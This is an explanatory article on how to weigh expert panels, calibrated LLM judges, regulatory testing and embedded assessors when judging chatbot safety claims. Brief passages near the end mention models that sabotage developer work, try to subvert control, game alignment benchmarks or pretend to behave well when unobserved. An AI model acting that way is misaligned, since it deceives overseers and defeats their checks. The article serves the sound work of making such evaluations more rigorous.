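When expert labels are very scarce, researchers can also limit how much their estimates of the judge's error rates can vary. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a little bias but produces a steadier estimate. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested.

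Adding automated judges doesn't make up for a shortage of expert labels. Seven judges that each answer "safe" or "unsafe" can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, and a few hundred expert labels are too few to estimate how likely a response is to be safe given each combination. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, found that simple ways of combining seven judges had lower error than a table with a separate entry for every combination in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was clear in only 11.

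### How many expert ratings the judge can save

Kim turns the doubly robust estimator into a sample size formula. Suppose a study would need n* expert ratings without a judge. If the judge grades N cases and its grades explain a share R² of the variance in the experts' ratings, the number of expert ratings needed is:

n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

With n* = 200, R² = 0.70 and N = 2,000, the formula gives 0.30 / (0.005 − 0.00035), or 65 expert ratings instead of 200, so the automated grades replace about two thirds of the expert ratings. More than 2,000 automated grades would add little, because even an unlimited number would still require (1 − R²) × n*, or 60, expert ratings.

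| Variance the judge explains (R²) | Expert ratings needed with 2,000 automated grades | Minimum with unlimited automated grades |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 | 180 |
| 30% | 145 | 140 |
| 50% | 106 | 100 |
| 70% | 65 | 60 |
| 90% | 22 | 20 |

An automated judge can agree with experts on nearly every answer and still explain little of the variance in their ratings. The judge that flags 6% of answers agrees with the experts on 96% of all answers, mainly because both accept most of them. It explains only 39% of the variance, so using its grades can reduce the number of expert ratings needed for the same precision from 200 to about 121 at best.

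Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot, and Kim warns that a pilot that overestimates it leads them to collect too few expert ratings. If a developer plans for an R² of 70% and collects 65 ratings, but the true value is 50%, the study is only as precise as one with 126 expert ratings alone. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

An automated judge can also explain less of the variance in expert ratings when the experts are inconsistent. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a pooled ICC of 0.269. With experts that inconsistent, even a judge that measured each answer's underlying quality perfectly could explain only about 27% of the variance in one psychiatrist's ratings, unless it also learned that psychiatrist's habits. If it didn't, at least 146 of every 200 expert ratings would still be needed.

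In Kim's formula, each case has one rater, whose rating counts as the gold standard. A developer that wants a result about clinicians in general still needs several clinicians as raters, just as it would in a study without an automated judge.

### Which cases experts should see

Expert ratings are most useful on cases where the automated judge predicts them badly. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and language models on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86. Checking every aspect equally often would waste experts' time.

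In one of Kim's examples, a judge grades 500 easy cases, where it explains 80% of the variance, and 500 hard ones, where it explains 30%. To match 200 expert ratings, experts need to rate 94 cases, 33 easy and 61 hard. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102 ratings, and a poor split of 150 easy cases and 45 hard ones would take 195. When the judge explains 60% and 30%, the best split saves barely 2% compared with equal rates, so small differences between groups aren't worth much planning.

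The saving can be larger when failures are rare, as the last row of the earlier table shows. There, about half of the flagged answers are unsafe, and fewer than 1% of the others are. The best number of ratings for a group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the experts' ratings within it, so the flagged answers get 26% of the ratings even though they make up only 6% of the total. There is still about a one in five chance that none of the 185 unflagged answers that the experts rate is unsafe, so the developer should report an upper bound for that group too.

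Sampling the same number of cases from every group can give a less accurate estimate than a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they sampled equally from each group and 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal sampling did badly because many of the labels went to confidence levels that GPT-5.5 rarely reported.

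These rules make the estimate of the overall rate more precise. A developer may also want extra expert ratings of conversations about suicide because mistakes there do more harm, even if the judge does well on them. Weighting each case by the inverse of its probability of selection keeps the estimate unbiased.

### The factor-of-two limit

There is a general limit on how much any judge can help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered every method that gives an unbiased estimate from a random sample of expert labels and any number of automated ones. When both the experts and the judge give yes-or-no verdicts, no such method can make an expert label worth more than

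1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. This is the same limit as Kim's minimum, since ρ² is the share of variance the judge explains.

Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The proof applies when the judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer.

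That condition is easier to meet in safety tests than it sounds. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the experts 99% of the time. A much better judge might catch all 100 unsafe answers in a set of 10,000 but also flag 100 safe ones. It too agrees with the experts 99% of the time, so the limit still applies. As chatbots become safer, a judge has to make fewer mistakes to avoid the limit.

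Judges that are better than the model can further reduce the need for expert labels. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. Reducing expert labels to a tenth would therefore require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. That may be realistic when judging is much easier than answering, such as when the judge only has to check whether a reply to someone in crisis names a crisis service. Dorner and colleagues also note that having experts review more of some kinds of case than others can get around the factor-of-two limit, but their experiments suggest that the extra gain is usually small.

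In their tests on a multiple-choice benchmark and on comparisons of chatbot answers, the possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses. It assumes that the developer wants an unbiased estimate. A developer can use fewer labels if it accepts some bias or assumes that the judge's errors haven't changed since an earlier study, but in the second case its claim depends on that assumption.

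### The alternative annotator test

Many developers would prefer to check the judge once and then stop asking experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for when this is justified. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person and measure how closely the judge and that person each match the remaining people on every item.
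2. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to replace.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

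With three experts, the judge has to beat two. Suppose the judge does at least as well as one expert on 75% of items, and that expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The gap of 0.10 is smaller than the allowance, so the judge can still beat that expert if there are enough items to show that the result isn't due to chance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But an overall pass could hide large differences between aspects of the answers. On a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, GPT-4o passed overall. When the researchers tested ten aspects separately, every model passed on sensitivity and every model failed on four others.

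The standard version of the test is a poor check on whether a judge catches rare failures. Suppose three experts agree about all 100 answers and call four unsafe. A judge that calls everything safe ties with each expert on 96 answers and loses on four. The gap is 0.04, far below the allowance of 0.2, so the judge beats all three experts under the test despite missing every unsafe answer. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for data in which one label is much more common than the other, and a safety evaluation should use it.

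*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. The test replaces one human label per item with the judge's label and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. With three labels per item, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The judge that calls everything safe would fail, because the margin is zero when the experts agree perfectly. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompting method.

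Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when people agree at least fairly well, with an alpha of 0.2 or more. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists reached that level only on active listening, so their ratings of the other seven factors were too inconsistent to qualify a judge. A judge can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority of the experts, because the test compares it with a typical expert.

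Passing the test supports using the judge in place of one more similar expert, on the same kind of case and with the same rubric. It is not evidence that the failure rate the judge reports is accurate or that the judge detects the most dangerous answers. The developer should keep the expert labels from the test because, if they came from a random sample, it can also use them to correct the judge's average.

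### Errors in the expert labels

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct, so if the experts are wrong, the correction moves the judge's result towards their mistakes. Suppose experts mislabel 30% of unsafe answers as safe, independently of the judge. The judge's correct flags on those answers then look like false alarms, and its measured specificity falls from 0.97 to about 0.961. The Rogan–Gladen formula then estimates that 2.7% of answers are unsafe instead of 3.9%, the same rate the experts would have reported if they had rated every answer themselves.

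Experts' false alarms also distort the result. Suppose experts label 1% of safe answers as unsafe. Because safe answers are so common, these mislabelled answers make up about a fifth of all answers labelled unsafe. The judge correctly passes most of them, so its measured sensitivity drops from 80% to about 65%, and a developer might replace a good judge because of the panel's errors.

A few wrong labels in a small calibration set can noticeably change the estimated failure rate. The judge flagged 6 of the 200 answers that experts had labelled safe. If 2 of those 6 were actually unsafe, correcting their labels would raise the estimate from 3.9% to 5.1%.

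The judge's errors are hardest to detect when experts make the same ones. If experts copy the judge's verdicts, its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 1. The formula then returns the judge's original 6%, which now appears to be confirmed by experts. Blind labelling prevents copying, but it can't prevent mistakes that experts and the judge make for the same reason, such as overlooking a question that the chatbot should have asked.

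A second expert should recheck some of the labels blind, including a random sample of those that agreed with the judge. If the second expert rechecked only the disputed labels, every change would raise the judge's apparent accuracy. Where experts disagree about the standard, the developer can run the correction separately with each expert's labels and report how much the result changes.

### When the calibration expires

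A calibration describes how one judge, with one set of instructions, grades one model's answers to one mix of prompts. If any of these changes, the old error rates may no longer apply.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot's answers warmer but no safer, and the judge now catches only 60% of the unsafe ones instead of 80%. The share of answers it flags falls from 6% to 5.2%. If the developer still uses the old calibration, the estimated failure rate falls from 3.9% to 2.9%, and the developer wrongly reports that the chatbot has become safer.

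Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error with real models. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. After a Rogan–Gladen correction with one calibration for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, or 19 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. This correction divides the gap between the judge's scores by the formula's denominator, here about 0.38, so it made the gap 2.6 times as large and could not reverse it. The error arose because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, which a shared calibration can't correct for.

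With separate calibration sets, weighted prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but still overestimated its lead, at 14 or 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and weakening the claim when they are low or differ between models. Comparing two chatbot versions therefore requires expert labels for both.

A judge can also change without notice when its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an *anchor set*, a fixed set of human-labeled items that the judge regrades at intervals. Since the items never change, a shift in their grades must come from the judge. If the judge's specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.94, the old calibration would make an unchanged failure rate of 3.9% look like 7.6%. In an anchor set with 200 safe answers, the judge would wrongly flag about six more than before.

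An anchor set can't reveal a change in what users write. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can agree less with people as new kinds of cases arrive. Detecting this drop in agreement requires new expert labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests a warning sign that needs no new labels, which is the share of new cases whose scores fall outside the range that people have labelled. This check will miss a new kind of failure if its scores fall within that range.

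| What changed | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The judge or its instructions | The new judge's grades for the existing calibration set |
| The chatbot | Expert labels for a random sample of the new version's answers |
| The users' prompts | Expert labels for a random sample of recent conversations |

The developer can reuse its old expert labels only if it has changed just the judge and kept the same chatbot and prompts.

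Regular relabelling is feasible where the task is simple. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system where people relabel about 300 items a week. The developers score the judge and each person against the majority label, and revise the judge's rubric if its score falls more than two standard deviations below the average person's. Psychiatrists would need much longer to label 300 conversations about suicide, so a chatbot developer is more likely to have them relabel after each major update and run the anchor set in between.

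## How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

A developer publishing a safety claim may have a panel's ratings, a corrected failure rate from an LLM judge and an outside audit, all favourable. Counting favourable results is a poor way to judge the claim, because some of them might have been favourable even if the claim were false.

### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result supports a claim:

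likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

By Bayes' rule, the new odds that the claim is true are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Passing a panel is weak evidence of alignment when almost any model would have passed, even if the panel was blind and its results were carefully analysed. If an aligned model is certain to pass and a misaligned one passes 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that the model was aligned (odds of 4 to 1) should then raise that estimate to only 81.6%.

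A failure would be much stronger evidence than a pass. If experts wrongly fail an aligned model 2% of the time and correctly fail a misaligned one 10% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, which lowers the probability of alignment from 80% to 44%. The 2% error rate hardly changes the ratio for a pass.

The same ratings can be strong evidence against one alternative and nearly useless against another. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations about self-harm, and a panel finds no dangerous answers in a random sample of 300. If the claim is true, the chance of finding none is 97%. If the real rate is 3%, the chance is about 0.01%, so the result is about 9,000 times as likely under the developer's claim. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 74%, and the result is only 1.3 times as likely under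 the claim. A developer can make almost any result look decisive by considering only a much worse alternative, so it should name the most plausible way its claim could be false.

It is hard to estimate how often a bad model would pass, but planted failures give a rough figure. With its best tool, the auditor in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in 58% of investigations, so a clean result would have a ratio of at most 1/0.42, or 2.4, and less if real problems are harder to find than planted ones. Without such a test, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess. If a misaligned model would pass somewhere between 50% and 99% of the time, the ratio for a pass is between 2 and 1.01. The developer should write the range down before the panel starts, because after a pass people may be tempted to decide that a bad model would surely have failed.

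### Why a panel and its judge count only once

Multiplying the ratios of two results is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × P(B if true, given A) / P(B if false, given A)

A panel and an LLM judge calibrated on that panel are a clear example of dependent evidence. Suppose 20% of unacceptable models fail in a way the experts don't recognise, such as leaving out a question about a suicide plan, so the panel passes all of them. The other 80% fail in ways the experts would recognise, but sometimes too rarely to show up in a small sample, so the panel passes one in eight of this group. Overall, the panel passes 30% of unacceptable models.

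The judge grades 100,000 conversations and catches every model whose failures the experts would recognise. It passes the remaining 20% of unacceptable models because the developer corrected its grades to match those of experts who saw nothing wrong. Acceptable models always pass both tests. The last column assumes that the model had a 50% chance of being acceptable before testing.

| Evidence | Unacceptable models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is acceptable |
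|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 30% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Judge calibrated on the panel | 20% | 5 | 83% |
| Both, wrongly treated as independent | 6% | 16.7 | 94% |
| Both, treated correctly | 20% | 5 | 83% |

Once the judge has passed a model, the panel's pass adds no evidence, because any model that gets past the judge would also have got past the panel. The two passes together therefore have a ratio of 5, not 16.7. The panel's labels are still essential, because the judge's grades would be hard to interpret without them.

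A second panel with different training could add more than another million automated grades. If the second panel caught half the failures the first didn't recognise, only 10% of unacceptable models would pass everything, and the ratio would rise to 10.

Outside testers can also repeat the developer's evidence without adding to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. Rerunning the developer's own tests is useful because it confirms that the developer reported the results honestly, but it won't reveal a problem that those tests can't detect.

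### What regulators ask for

Medical regulators have long had to weigh studies that rely on experts against automated tests. For radiology detection software, the FDA distinguishes reader studies from *standalone testing*, which runs the software by itself on cases with known answers.

FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) recommends standalone testing for every new device and for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The guidance isn't binding, but some of the rules behind it are. According to FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), makers of software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules on X-rays or tooth decay must show that it improves readers' performance, which standalone testing can't show, however many scans it includes.

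Testing a program on its own and testing how well people do with its help measure different things. Innolitics lists both results for a program that marks dark areas around the roots of teeth on X-rays. On its own, the program found 66.4% of the individual areas. Readers found 16.2 percentage points more of them with the program than without it, and nobody could have calculated that improvement from the 66.4%.

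Some of the FDA's advice would improve chatbot studies with little change:

- Manufacturers may add extra diseased or difficult cases to a test set, but the FDA advises against choosing cases by how the device performed on them. OpenAI built its October 2025 mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.
- The FDA discourages reusing test cases, because developers can tune software to them without meaning to. If a manufacturer does reuse them, it should limit how often each case appears, log every access and keep the cases away from the people who build the algorithm.
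- When experts set the right answers, the FDA recommends allowing for their disagreement. One method is to redraw the panel at random many times and see how much the result moves.
- A new device should be compared with the old one mark by mark, since two devices with the same sensitivity can find different things. Two chatbot versions with the same failure rate may likewise fail different users.

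The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is less specific about study design and more specific about who does the testing. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, who can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, but they can choose the number of experts and cases. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or they search early and find nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is the right approach, because a missing test should not raise or lower the estimated odds that the model is safe.

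The FDA can ask for a particular study because it regulates a product with a stated use, such as finding lung nodules. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, so the Code relies more on outside evaluators to choose suitable methods, which makes their judgment part of the evidence.

### Safety cases and system cards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Experts judge a model's answers in a panel study, and with a safety case they can also judge the argument itself, including whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

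The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that particular dangers are low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model, or a less capable one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

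In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This objection makes METR's agreement more informative. A reviewer who approved every report would probably approve a bad one too, so their approval would be little evidence that a report was good.

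A reviewer needs a definite claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Two experts can agree with a conclusion such as "very low risk" and mean different things by it if it comes without a number or a description of what would count against it.

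Developers publish many of their test results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model, but these rarely make it easy to combine expert and automated results. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation reported both together, but it omitted the baselines and absolute figures readers need to estimate how likely the experts' result would have been if the update had had no effect.

The weight a result deserves also depends on the reasoning setting used in the test. In the August update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI tested safety, including mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most use happens there. It tested capabilities at the highest setting to find an upper bound. The safety results are therefore reasonable evidence of how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. To conclude that a problem is absent, readers would also need safety results at the highest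 setting, where the model may behave differently.

### Experts inside the company

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside experts work inside their offices as *embedded assessors*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

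A clinician on a panel sees answers that somebody else selected, while an embedded evaluator can look for evidence outside those answers. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers, because a model could do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

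The first projects differ in size and access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project whose access, it states, isn't comparable to an employee's.

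| Assessor | Size or length | Question | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Do models try to subvert their developers' control, and would anyone notice? | OpenAI can request redactions, and has to attest to what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
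| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will test: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. A panel that rates outputs could help test the second claim. Testing the other three requires training data, monitoring records and the model's written reasoning.

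Inside access should therefore make a clean result more informative, but only to the extent that readers can trust that they would have seen bad findings. Suppose an embedded team would find a serious problem, if one existed, 40% of the time. If the team can publish freely, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If the company secretly removed half of the bad findings, readers would see a clean report 80% of the time when there was a problem, and the ratio would fall to 1.25.

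METR, Apollo and Transluce can all disclose when restrictions affected their conclusions. This restores some of the weight their reports lose to restrictions, because readers can tell whether the conclusions were affected, but readers still can't check the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to rely on METR's reading of it.

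Assessors may also withhold criticism without being asked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier assessment of several companies, acknowledges that its evaluators sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to their main assessment. The evaluators stood by their conclusions. Their admission was unusually candid, and other assessors who need a company's cooperation probably face pressure to do the same.

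Evaluators' independence also varies. METR and Transluce took no payment for these projects, although the companies covered costs such as computing. Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both AI companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that experts worry about the companies choosing their own reviewers. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's project but argues that it provides less access than the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

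Embedded teams are small panels too, and their members usually share an employer and an outlook. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different questions, which lets them examine more topics but won't show how much they would agree on the same evidence. Having two teams separately examine the same training run would measure that, just as a reader study measures agreement by giving readers the same cases.

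### Experts first or scale first

People who give expert judgment priority point out that a failure rate counts only what the rubric defines as a failure. Someone has to decide, for example, that a warm reply is unacceptable if it never asks about a suicide plan. If a judge overlooks the missing question, grading 300,000 conversations instead of 300 won't correct the error. An expert may also notice a danger that the rubric omits.

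The best objection to relying on expert panels is that experts often disagree or make mistakes. Three psychiatrists who had prepared together barely agreed about boundaries. Most of the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages left errors in them, and an AI model exposed mistakes in physicists' own solutions. These failures are a good reason not to let a panel's average settle a safety claim, but a weaker reason to do without experts, because a developer can't measure a judge's mistakes without some labels it trusts more than the judge's.

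The case for trusting large automated tests first is that, unlike panels, they can cover hundreds of thousands of conversations, enough to reveal rare failures, and can be run on every new version of a chatbot.

A large test finds only failures that its prompts trigger and its judge recognises. For any other failure, a clean result is no evidence either way, however large the sample, because it is equally likely whether or not the model has the problem. Developers also run the same automated tests repeatedly, which makes it easy to train models to pass them. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. New cases written by experts are less exposed to this problem, at least the first time a developer uses them.

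Much of this disagreement disappears when the claim is specific. Large samples deserve more weight when the question is how often a known failure happens. Expert assessments deserve more weight when the question is whether something is a failure at all, or when a product is so new that nobody has a tested rubric for a judge to apply. A developer with a good rubric and a limited budget should usually have its experts label a random sample and read the worst conversations the judge flags, instead of running a separate panel on a few hundred invented prompts.

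### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence that deserves the most weight | What a small panel adds | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model sometimes fails in this way | One confirmed failure on a realistic prompt | Often enough by itself | Dismissing the failure because the sample was small |
| Comparison: one version is better than another | The same experts rating both versions blind on new cases, with automated tests calibrated separately for each version | Good evidence of large differences | Reading "no significant difference" as "no harm" |
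| Rate: the model fails this often | Automated grades for a random sample of real conversations, corrected with expert labels | The labels for the correction | Treating a rate on hard or invented prompts as the rate in real use |
| Absence: the model doesn't fail in this way | Very large random samples, directed searches with a known detection rate, and monitoring after release | An upper bound of about 3/n, or higher if experts miss failures | Treating zero observed failures as a zero rate |
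| Disposition: the model behaves well for reasons that will still apply elsewhere | Training records, internal activity, written reasoning, and behaviour when the model believes nobody is watching | Very little if a pretending model would also pass | Counting several dependent passes as separate evidence |

Readers can weigh a panel study properly only if it reports:

- how many experts the organisers invited, how many took part, who paid them, and how many rated each case;
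- where the cases came from, and whether anyone chose them because a model had failed on them;
- the exact model version, instructions and reasoning setting;
- what the experts saw before they rated, including any AI output;
- the full rubric and the rule for combining ratings;
- each expert's ratings for each model, with absolute counts as well as relative changes;
- a confidence interval that allows for both experts and cases, and the population it covers;
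- the share of planted failures that the experts caught;
- any LLM judge that the developer calibrated on the same labels;
- what the developer could redact, and whether it did.
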